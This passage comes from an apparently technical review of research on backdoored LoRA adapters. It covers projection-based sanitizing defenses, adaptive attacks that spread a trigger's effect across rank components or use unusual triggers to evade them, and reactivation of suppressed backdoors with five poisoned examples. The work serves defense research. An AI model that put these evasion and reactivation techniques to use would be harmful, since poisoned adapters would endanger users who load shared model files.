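| Aggressive removal during training | 0% | – | – | – |
| Ten conflicting targets | 0% | – | – | – |

(For the adapter with five triggers, Fu and Gao also report an ASR of 61.8% on 1,000 queries. They give exactly the same figure for a different adapter with three triggers, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

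In the last two rows, training never produced a working backdoor, so the projection had nothing to remove. These rows are failed attacks rather than successes for the projection. They do show that training harder against the defense can destroy the backdoor itself, but this may depend on the attacker's resources. The adaptive tests appear to use the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or longer training might produce a working backdoor despite the same pressure to evade the defense.

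The adapter with two payloads shows why overloading failed. Although the payloads were very different, the strongest trigger-difference direction held 81% of the energy of the differences and the second only 10%. Fu and Gao attribute this to measuring only on the prompt, before the model has written any of the payload. In their account, the measurement picks up the switch from a normal reply to a planted one, and both payloads used the same switch. Removing a second direction brought the reduction in B's norm to 32.3% with no further benefit.

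If the last column measures the norm of B, as similar figures do elsewhere in the paper, the defender's edit removed about 23% of the periodic-removal adapter's energy, compared with about 35% for the standard poisoned adapter. Eight equally strong directions would each hold 12.5%, so periodic removal may have moved the adapter about halfway toward an even spread, though this compares only two single adapters. Periodic removal also made the backdoor less sensitive to phrases that resembled the trigger, which reduced the ASR on 240 queries to 17.5% before any defense.

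### Triggers other than a fixed ending

Fu and Gao also varied the kind of trigger. They did not design these adapters to defeat the projection, but an attacker who expects the defender to test phrases at the end of a prompt would naturally consider something else. In every case, the defender computed the direction from polite phrases alone. The cosine column shows how closely that direction matched the strongest direction of B:

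| Trigger | ASR before | Median cosine | ASR, 1 direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 100% | 0.92 | 0% |
| Ordinary business phrases | 100% | 0.90 | 0% |
| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 0.89 | 8.3% |
| Double negative | 100% | 0.93 | 54.2% |
| Two clauses together, loose version | 100% | 0.92 | 0% |
| Two clauses together, strict version | 25% | 0.93 | 0% |

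Removing six directions instead of one lowered the ASR to 0% in every row.

The two-clause triggers were supposed to work only when both clauses appeared, but in the loose version, the closing clause alone activated the backdoor 91.7% of the time. Although the strict version never activated on one clause alone, it activated on the full trigger only a quarter of the time. A more selective backdoor is harder to discover by accident, but in this small model it was also much less reliable. The zero ASR in the last row is weak evidence that the defense works. If the test used 12 prompts, as many of Fu and Gao's tests did, successful attacks fell from three to none, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

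The double negative is the clear failure. Fu and Gao believe that rewriting a whole sentence spreads the trigger's effect over several directions, but the cosines suggest another possibility. The direction computed from polite phrases matched this adapter's dominant direction as closely as it did in any other adapter, and the projection removed it, yet more than half of the attacks still worked. The backdoor could be spread out, or it could depend mainly on a single direction that polite phrases don't reveal. Removing six of eight directions would stop it in both cases, so that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would remove only the direction computed from sentences with double negatives. If this stopped the backdoor, the weakness would be the choice of phrases, not the removal of only one direction.

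The cosine is also no use as a warning sign. It was highest for the adapter on which the projection did worst.

### The model on which projection failed

Projection failed to remove a backdoor from an adapter for Spark-X2.6-4B even though the attack was not designed to evade the defense. Fu and Gao poisoned the adapter as part of their ordinary tests, and the exact trigger still worked every time after projection. The attack success rate on 240 queries fell only from 17.5% to 16.2% (from 42 successes to 39).

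The researchers first looked for simpler explanations. Setting B to zero lowered the ASR to 0%, so the base model was not the source of the behavior. Noise in the estimated direction was not the cause either, since the differences for the same phrase had an average cosine of 0.87, close to the 0.93 in the 0.5B model. To test whether it mattered which modules the adapter changed, they trained an adapter for the 0.5B model that changed only the feed-forward modules, and the projection still lowered the ASR from 25% to 0%.

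The remaining explanation, from Fu and Gao, is that the backdoor is spread redundantly over all eight rank components. The scaling test on Spark supports this but doesn't prove it. Fu and Gao also say the projection works because of a gap between the two largest singular values of B, so it should fail in a model where the two are nearly equal. The paper doesn't give these values for Spark, so this prediction is unchecked. It's also unclear whether the spread comes from the model's architecture, the 4-bit weights or this training run, though the 4-bit weights alone can't be the cause, because the projection worked on four other models in that format.

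For an attacker, the cause matters less than the existence of such a backdoor. None of the adapters that Fu and Gao trained against their own defense survived it, but one they trained normally did. Fu and Gao never reproduced Spark's resistance on purpose, so their adaptive tests don't show the worst case.

### Why spreading defeats the removal of one direction

Suppose the trigger's effect on a module is spread equally over eight perpendicular directions. Each holds one eighth of the energy, and the strength of what remains is the square root of the remaining energy:

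```
after removing n of 8 equal directions:

strength left = √(1 − n/8)

n = 1:  √0.875 ≈ 94%
n = 2:  √0.750 ≈ 87%
n = 6:  √0.250 = 50%
n = 7:  √0.125 ≈ 35%
```

In the adapter with two unrelated payloads, the strongest direction held 81% of the energy, so removing it left √0.19, or 44%, of the norm. The same edit is therefore severe for a concentrated backdoor but has little effect on one spread evenly across eight directions, where removing any one of them leaves 94%.

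In the scaling test on Spark, the trigger still worked a quarter of the time with B at half strength. If Spark's backdoor is spread evenly, removing six directions would also leave half its strength, so even that might not stop it. The two edits may have different effects at the same total strength, because scaling shrinks every direction while projection deletes some and keeps the rest. Fu and Gao don't report the six-direction edit on Spark. For backdoors of this kind, they recommend scaling B to 30% or less, or retraining on clean data.

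Removing more directions reduces the adapter's skill further because its task has to use the same eight directions. On the standard poisoned adapter, removing six reduced the norm of the whole update from 4.38 to 1.28, a loss of about 91% of its energy. An adapter whose task needed only one or two directions might still work, but only if the defender happened to keep them.

Scaling does no less damage to the adapter's ordinary performance. On Spark, lowering B to 30% raised the perplexity from 1.15 to 1.75, so the average loss per token quadrupled. Without a figure for the base model, we can't say what share of the adapter's gain was lost. Fu and Gao report that after five rounds of removal, the 0.5B model answered 36.0% of the 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the base model. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but it gives no sign that any of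 the adapter's benefit survived. They don't report how well the adapter with the double-negative trigger did its ordinary task after the larger edit.

An adaptive attacker can also succeed with a backdoor that only has to survive edits that leave the adapter useful. If projection removes the backdoor but also nearly all of the adapter's skill, the user gains nothing over deleting the file.

### What attack papers found when they tested defenses

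Researchers who design attacks have mostly tested them against detectors and further training, not against projection or pruning. *The Philosopher's Stone* (2023), an early example, describes adapters that insert a phishing link when the user asks for references. Most earlier defenses were designed for classifiers, so the team put together three general ones.

The largest singular values of the poisoned adapters formed a tight cluster, while those of clean adapters from Hugging Face varied widely. But clean adapters trained with the same settings as the poisoned ones also fell into the cluster, so the singular values reflected the training settings, not whether an adapter was poisoned. The poisoned adapters still produced the link at a high rate after further training on clean data for up to 3,750 steps, twice the length of the original training.

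Scanning with prompts was more promising. The researchers assumed the defender knew the attack's general purpose but not its trigger, and had four language models write 600 test prompts. For most adapters, 1% or fewer of the prompts produced the link, but for one adapter on a 33-billion-parameter model, 22 prompts did. Their wording was close enough to the real trigger to suggest that a defender could gradually recover it.

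The same study shows how much an attacker can gain by planning for a particular obstacle. Simple poisoned adapters produced the link almost every time on the model they were made for. Many of these backdoors were weaker on models that another adapter had already modified, where success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. A version designed to be combined with other adapters kept a success rate of 80% to 100%.

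The more recent attack by Chen and colleagues, published in December 2025, merges a poisoned adapter with a clean one for the same task. They tested it against three detectors, using two adapters with a fixed sentence as the trigger and two with a topic as the trigger:

| Detector | What it examines | Caught, sentence trigger | Caught, topic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Unusual words in the text | 3–5% | 0% |
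| PEFTGuard | The adapter's weights | 0% | 0% |
| LLMScan | The model's internal activity | 72–89% | 22–25% |

PEFTGuard classified every adapter from Chen and colleagues as clean, but their method of producing adapters may not have been represented in its training data. The weights-only classifier of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made no errors on test adapters made with a familiar recipe. Because both the classifiers and the test conditions differ, either could explain the gap. A classifier's accuracy on familiar attacks is weak evidence of how well it will detect attacks made with a different recipe.

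The advice to screen adapters first and sanitize only the suspicious ones has a serious weakness when the attacker expects the defense. An adapter that passes the screen is never projected, so the attacker has to defeat only the detector.

Chen and colleagues did not test any method that edits the weights. Their attack might be easier to prune than an ordinary backdoor, because the merging preserves the rank components that matter most for the task and puts more of the poisoned adapter into the others. Fine-Pruning deletes the least active components, but those may not be the ones that matter least for the task.

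### Whose attacks did the defense survive?

All the adaptive attacks on trigger-difference projection come from Fu and Gao themselves. They knew the method fully, as an adaptive test requires, and they published the cases where it failed. But they had less reason than an opponent to keep trying when an attack failed. As far as published work shows, nobody else has tested the projection.

Independent researchers have tested Safe LoRA repeatedly, but not with adapters built to survive it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that Safe LoRA preserved task performance but gave very little protection against LoRATK, an existing backdoor attack that spreads through shared adapters. We would expect this, because Safe LoRA targets damage to safety training rather than backdoor triggers.

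*Colluding LoRA* (2026) examines a different threat, in which two adapters cause harm in combination. The researchers computed Safe LoRA's alignment scores for each adapter separately. Benign adapters scored highest, openly harmful ones lowest, and colluding ones mostly in between, but the differences were too small to separate the groups. The paper suggests that the scores reflect coherent instruction following as well as safety, so an adapter that sticks to an ordinary dialogue format looks much like a benign one. The test does not show how the model behaves after Safe LoRA edits the adapters. Still, it highlights that every method that sanitizes one file at a time assumes the harm is present in that file.

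*SaLoRA* (2025), which presents a rival method for preserving safety during training, tested both methods against an automatically optimized string of text that the attacker adds to harmful prompts. SaLoRA resisted this attack clearly better than Safe LoRA. But the test doesn't show whether a malicious adapter can get past Safe LoRA, because the attack changes the prompt rather than the adapter, and the researchers optimized the string on other models. Which method does better also depends on the model. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared the two using ordinary harmful requests, SaLoRA had the lower ASR on Llama (40.58% against 62.12%), but Safe LoRA had a much lower ASR on Gemma (4.04% against 54.62%).

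*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* comes closest to an adaptive test of Safe LoRA. It found that the same kind of projection did no better against adapted attackers than shrinking the adapter.

Even less evidence supports CSULoRA against an attacker who expects it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues did not test an attack that confines the harm to the subspace CSULoRA preserves. Arazzi and colleagues tested the method independently, also without an adaptive attacker, and it still left most of the harm in place. An attacker who had studied the method would be at least as likely to succeed.

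## Does a sanitized adapter stay clean under further training?

Users often keep training a model after adding an adapter, for example on their own documents. If some of that data is poisoned, a backdoor that sanitizing had suppressed may return, which is called reactivation. In Fu and Gao's tests, one pass over five poisoned examples restored the backdoor after nearly every sanitizing edit. But a base model that had never had the backdoor learned it in two passes, so the practical danger depends on whether an attacker can get poisoned examples into the later training.

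### Five poisoned examples

Fu and Gao merge the sanitized adapter into the base model, attach a new rank-8 adapter, and train it on five poisoned examples. They measure the ASR on 12 prompts after each epoch, meaning each pass through the five examples. These are results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

| Starting point | ASR before | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | Loss in first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
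| Base model, no adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| One-sided projection (B only) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Two-sided projection, strongest singular direction | 0% | 97.2% | 100% | 0.685 |
| Two-sided projection, measured directions | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 0.480 |
| "LoRA-Patch" weight edit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |

The loss shows how much of a head start the sanitized models had. A loss of 0.399 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% per training token, compared with 10% for a loss of 2.270. The gap between one-sided projection and the base model was the same in a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds. It was smaller for an adapter that planted a phishing message in Chinese, because the base model reached 25% after one epoch in that case.

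Pruning rank components and cutting the strongest singular direction did no better, with ASRs of 91.7% to 100% after one epoch. Rounding the projected weights to lower precision did not help much either, and the ASR returned to 91.7% even at two bits per weight.

The "LoRA-Patch" row refers to Fu and Gao's weight edit, not to the run-time steering method of Huo and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could reactivate a backdoor after OrthoPurify, using 10 to 500 poisoned examples on defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. This contradicts Fu and Gao's statement that the recent directional defenses, including OrthoPurify, were tested only before further training. Models defended with two pruning methods regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 examples, while the rate after OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker has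 to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. However, they didn't include a model that never had the backdoor for comparison, so their results can't show whether OrthoPurify returned the model to that state.

### Why the backdoor returns so quickly

Fu and Gao's Theorem 2 covers two ways of continuing the training. In the first, the user keeps training the sanitized B and A themselves. One-sided projection changes only B, so A still responds to the trigger as it did before. Let a be the r numbers that A passes to B on a triggered prompt, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One training step with learning rate η then gives:

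```
B  ←  B − η β g aᵀ,   where β = α/r is the adapter's scaling factor

along the removed direction u:

uᵀB  goes from  0  to  −η β (uᵀg) aᵀ
```

Suppose the removed direction is the first output, A sends (3, 0) on a triggered prompt and (0, 1) on an ordinary one, and g = (−1, 0), which means that a larger first output would make the planted reply more likely. With β = 1 and η = 0.1:

```
first row of B:              (0, 0)  →  (0.3, 0)
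output, triggered prompt:    0.3 · 3 = 0.9
output, ordinary prompt:     0.3 · 0 = 0
```

One step restores an output that appears only with the trigger, because A had already learned to tell the two prompts apart.

Fu and Gao measured this gradient on the projected adapter and found some of it along u in all 168 modules. On average, 3.5% of the gradient's energy was along u, about 31 times what they would expect for a random direction. A clean model also needs a gradient toward the planted reply to learn the backdoor, so without the same measurement on a clean model, it is hard to say how much of the 3.5% comes from the old backdoor. They report no ASR for this kind of training.

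In the reactivation test, the user merges the adapter before further training, so the new training has no separate A to use. To confirm this, Fu and Gao set B to zero and kept the poisoned A intact. The merged model then behaved like the base model, with an ASR of 0% after one epoch and a loss of 2.266.

In a merged model, the head start comes from the part of the update that projection did not remove. This part carries 58% of the norm of the trigger differences, or about 34% of their energy. The new adapter only has to strengthen this signal, whereas in a clean model it has to learn the whole response.

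Two controls show that the direction of the remaining update matters more than its size. When Fu and Gao scrambled the columns of the poisoned B without changing the update's norm, the ASR after one epoch was 0%, even though this update was larger than the projected one. When they instead added enough random noise to more than double the poisoned adapter's norm, the ASR was still 100%.

### How much of the signal has to go

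Fu and Gao also ran the reactivation test after each of their six rounds of two-sided projection:

| Rounds | Trigger signal left (norm) | Reduction in B's norm | ASR after 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.30% | 19.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.56% | 30.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.43% | 40.3% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.72% | 49.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.85% | 57.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.36% | 66.8% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the remaining signal and the ASR was 0.986. The norm of the whole update also fell in every round, so the correlation alone does not show whether the signal or the norm matters. The scrambled and noisy adapters are better evidence that the signal matters.

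The exact figures may not carry over to other adapters. In a separate test with 50 prompts and three seeds, a single two-sided round gave an ASR of 48.7% after one epoch, rather than 100%. Projecting the inputs seems to have added little in the longer series, since five rounds on B alone left 18.04% of the signal and an ASR of 16.7% (two successful prompts out of 12 instead of one).

After two epochs, the attack success rate was 100% regardless of the number of rounds. Fu and Gao conclude that an edit that only removes parts of an adapter can at best restore the base model, which learns the backdoor just as fast.

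### Removing six directions at once

Running the prompts again for every round is unnecessary. Rank-6 erasure, which Fu and Gao call dual-subspace erasure, finds all six directions from the same 84 prompts that trigger-difference projection uses:

```
U  =  six strongest directions of the changes in the module's output
S  =  six strongest directions of the changes in the r numbers between A and B
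Q  =  perpendicular unit vectors spanning the columns of AᵀS

B  ←  (I − UUᵀ) B
A  ←  A (I − QQᵀ)
```

The edit reduces a rank-8 adapter to at most rank 2. On the standard poisoned adapter, it reduced B's norm by 66.5% and left 16.49% of the trigger signal. The attack success rate was 0% after one epoch and 100% after two, both on the original 12 prompts and in the test with 50 prompts and three seeds.

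An empty adapter gives the same two results. Perplexity hardly separates them either, at 24.11 after rank-6 erasure and 24.59 for the base model.

Rank-6 erasure also stopped first-epoch reactivation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on InternLM2.5-1.8B the ASR returned to 100% after one epoch. Fu and Gao attribute this to InternLM's combined attention matrix, which puts three kinds of projection into the same eight rank components. They say InternLM needs the extension described next, but they report no reactivation result for the extension on that model.

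### Filling the gap from a clean adapter

Rank-6 erasure leaves six of the eight rank components empty. The extension, benign anchoring, fills them with directions from a reference adapter that the defender trusts:

```
kept    =  the update after rank-6 erasure, with output directions K
filler  =  six strongest singular directions of (I − KKᵀ) ΔW_reference
new ΔW  =  kept + filler
```

Projecting out K makes the filler's outputs perpendicular to those of the part the defender keeps. With a reference trained on 1,000 clean examples, the ASR on 12 prompts was 0% after one epoch, 25.0% after two, and 100% by the third. The larger, more reliable test gave 1.3% after one epoch and 43.3% after two.

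The protection also depended on the trigger. When Fu and Gao computed the directions from polite phrases, the ASR after one epoch was 0% for every kind of trigger they tried. After two epochs, it was 50% for ordinary business phrases and for clauses at the start or in the middle of a prompt, and 100% for double negatives and two-clause triggers.

The second part of Theorem 2 explains how a clean adapter can slow the attack. If G is the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples, measured at the base model, then for a small update:

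```
loss with reference  ≈  loss of base model + ⟨G, ΔW_reference⟩
```

A positive last term means that the reference makes the planted reply less likely, so the attacker's training has to raise the reply's probability from a lower starting point. Randomly rotating the reference's outputs removes this effect on average, because any rotation Q is as likely as −Q, and the two give the last term opposite values that cancel out.

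Fu and Gao randomly rotated the clean adapter's outputs, which left its norm and singular values unchanged. The loss in the first epoch still fell from 3.020 to 2.309, and the ASR after two epochs rose from 41.7% to 100%. The protection therefore comes from what the clean adapter has learned, which is probably ordinary answers to the same kind of technical request that compete with the planted command. A clean adapter trained on unrelated material might not help.

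Perplexity fell to 6.54 with benign anchoring, which looks like a recovery of the lost skill. But the reference adapters do slightly better on their own:

| What the user loads | Perplexity | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.59 | 0% | 100% |
| After rank-6 erasure | 24.11 | 0% | 100% |
| Clean adapter, 1,000 examples | 6.12 | 0% | 42.0% |
| Anchored with a 1,000-example reference | 6.54 | 1.3% | 43.3% |
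| Clean adapter, 100 examples | 6.68 | 6.7% | 76.0% |
| Anchored with a 100-example reference | 6.92 | 5.3% | 81.3% |

(The ASRs are averages over 50 prompts and three seeds.)

The part of the untrusted adapter that survived erasure has a norm of 1.28, while the anchored adapter has a norm of 9.89. Since the surviving part is perpendicular to the reference, their squared norms add, and the untrusted adapter contributes only 1.28²/9.89², or about 1.7%, of the total. Nearly everything the user loads comes from the reference, so the low perplexity is very weak evidence about the original adapter's skill.

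Someone with a good clean adapter for the task therefore seems to have little need for the untrusted one. Anchoring could be worthwhile if the untrusted adapter had a skill that the clean one lacked and that survived in the two remaining directions. Fu and Gao did not test such a case.

### What the attacker gains

The reactivation test assumes that the attacker can poison the user's later training, which requires much more access than publishing a file. An attacker with that access hardly needs the old backdoor, because five poisoned examples can plant a new one in the clean base model with one more epoch. Ordinary fine-tuning often runs for several epochs, and the CSULoRA experiments used three. Deleting the suspect adapter would not protect this user, who would have to check the training data instead.

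The head start could matter if later training were very short. It would matter much more if clean data could also revive the backdoor, but Fu and Gao used poisoned examples in every reactivation test. Their result is therefore better evidence that projection leaves part of the backdoor in the weights than that an attack would work in practice.

Older research suggests that an attacker could exploit such a remnant without any training. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) acknowledges that reactivating a backdoor by fine-tuning requires the attacker to change the defended model's weights, so it introduces an attack that only queries the model to find small input changes that reactivate the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also describes attacks that reactivate backdoors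 during normal use of a defended model.

If similar inputs exist for LoRA adapters, a sanitized adapter could be dangerous even to a user who never trains it again. The zero ASR in the 1,000-query test is some reassurance, but Fu and Gao chose its suffixes in advance, whereas an attacker could search for one that works on the sanitized adapter.

### Retraining on clean data

Clean retraining slows reactivation as well as benign anchoring does. Fu and Gao varied the number of clean examples and then ran the same test on 12 prompts:

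| Clean examples | Training time | Perplexity | ASR after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 8.03 | 100% |
| 100 | 69 seconds | 6.68 | 66.7% |
| 500 | 484 seconds | 6.37 | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 531 seconds | 6.12 | 41.7% |
| 2,000 | – | 5.35 | 45.9% |
| 5,000 | – | 4.45 | 33.3% |

In every case, the ASR was 0% after one epoch and 100% after three. Training on more than 500 examples had no clear benefit, since 41.7% and 33.3% differ by only one prompt. At the speed of the 1,000-example run, training on 5,000 examples would take about 44 minutes on the same hardware, while trigger-difference projection takes about five seconds.

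"Retraining" here seems to mean training a new adapter rather than repairing the suspect one. Fu and Gao's retrained 1,000-example adapter had almost the same first-epoch loss as the one they describe as entirely clean (3.023 and 3.020), and the training times were identical. They also note that retraining overwrites the original adapter's specialized weights. This avoids the backdoor but preserves none of the original adapter's particular skill.

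Continuing to train the suspect adapter is far less reliable. When Huo and colleagues fine-tuned on 300 clean math problems with the original training settings, the training barely affected their backdoors.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, offer an explanation for a related failure. In their experiments, the backdoor is in the pretrained weights, and the user trains a new LoRA adapter on clean data. Someone who merges an imperfectly sanitized adapter and then continues training is in a similar position, although the backdoors in the experiments were at full strength.

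The experiments used three language models, including LLaMA, on three text classification tasks. The trigger was either the rare token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". After LoRA training on clean data, the attack success rate (ASR) was still between 84% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger. Training all the weights instead lowered the ASR to between 9% and 78% on movie reviews but left it above 98% on a grammar task.

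Researchers had often blamed LoRA's low rank for this. Luong and Chen argue that the main problems are the update's weakness and its direction. They model the last step as a linear classifier and ask how large the scaling factor s has to be before the correct label beats the attacker's label on a triggered input:

```
s  >  (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre, σ_Δ   largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of BA
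ρ_bd         strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1
ρ_eff        how strongly BA favors the correct label,
             minus how much the trigger can change that
```

Suppose the largest singular value is 10 for the pretrained weights and 1 for the LoRA product, and ρ_eff is 0.5. Then s would have to exceed 20 for the strongest possible backdoor (ρ_bd = 1), but it was only 1 or 2 with the usual settings in these experiments. Setting ρ_bd to 1 is the safe choice in general, because the proof requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, while the stated assumption makes it a lower limit.

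Increasing s alone is not a good solution. In a test on LLaMA, the ASR stayed near its maximum until s was large and then dropped sharply, but very large values such as 128 also reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

Luong and Chen's alternative, RoRA, changes how the adapter is trained. It randomly drops some of the pretrained weights so that the adapter has to learn more of the task, and penalizes updates that overlap with the main pretrained directions. After training, it scales the update in the top three layers so that its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights.

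RoRA lowered the ASR on movie reviews to between 2% and 17%, but on the grammar task the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. The comparison also favors RoRA, because its figures are the best of several runs, while those for ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning come from an earlier study. Luong and Chen did not test RoRA on a backdoor that projection had already weakened, which would be the situation of someone who had merged a sanitized adapter.
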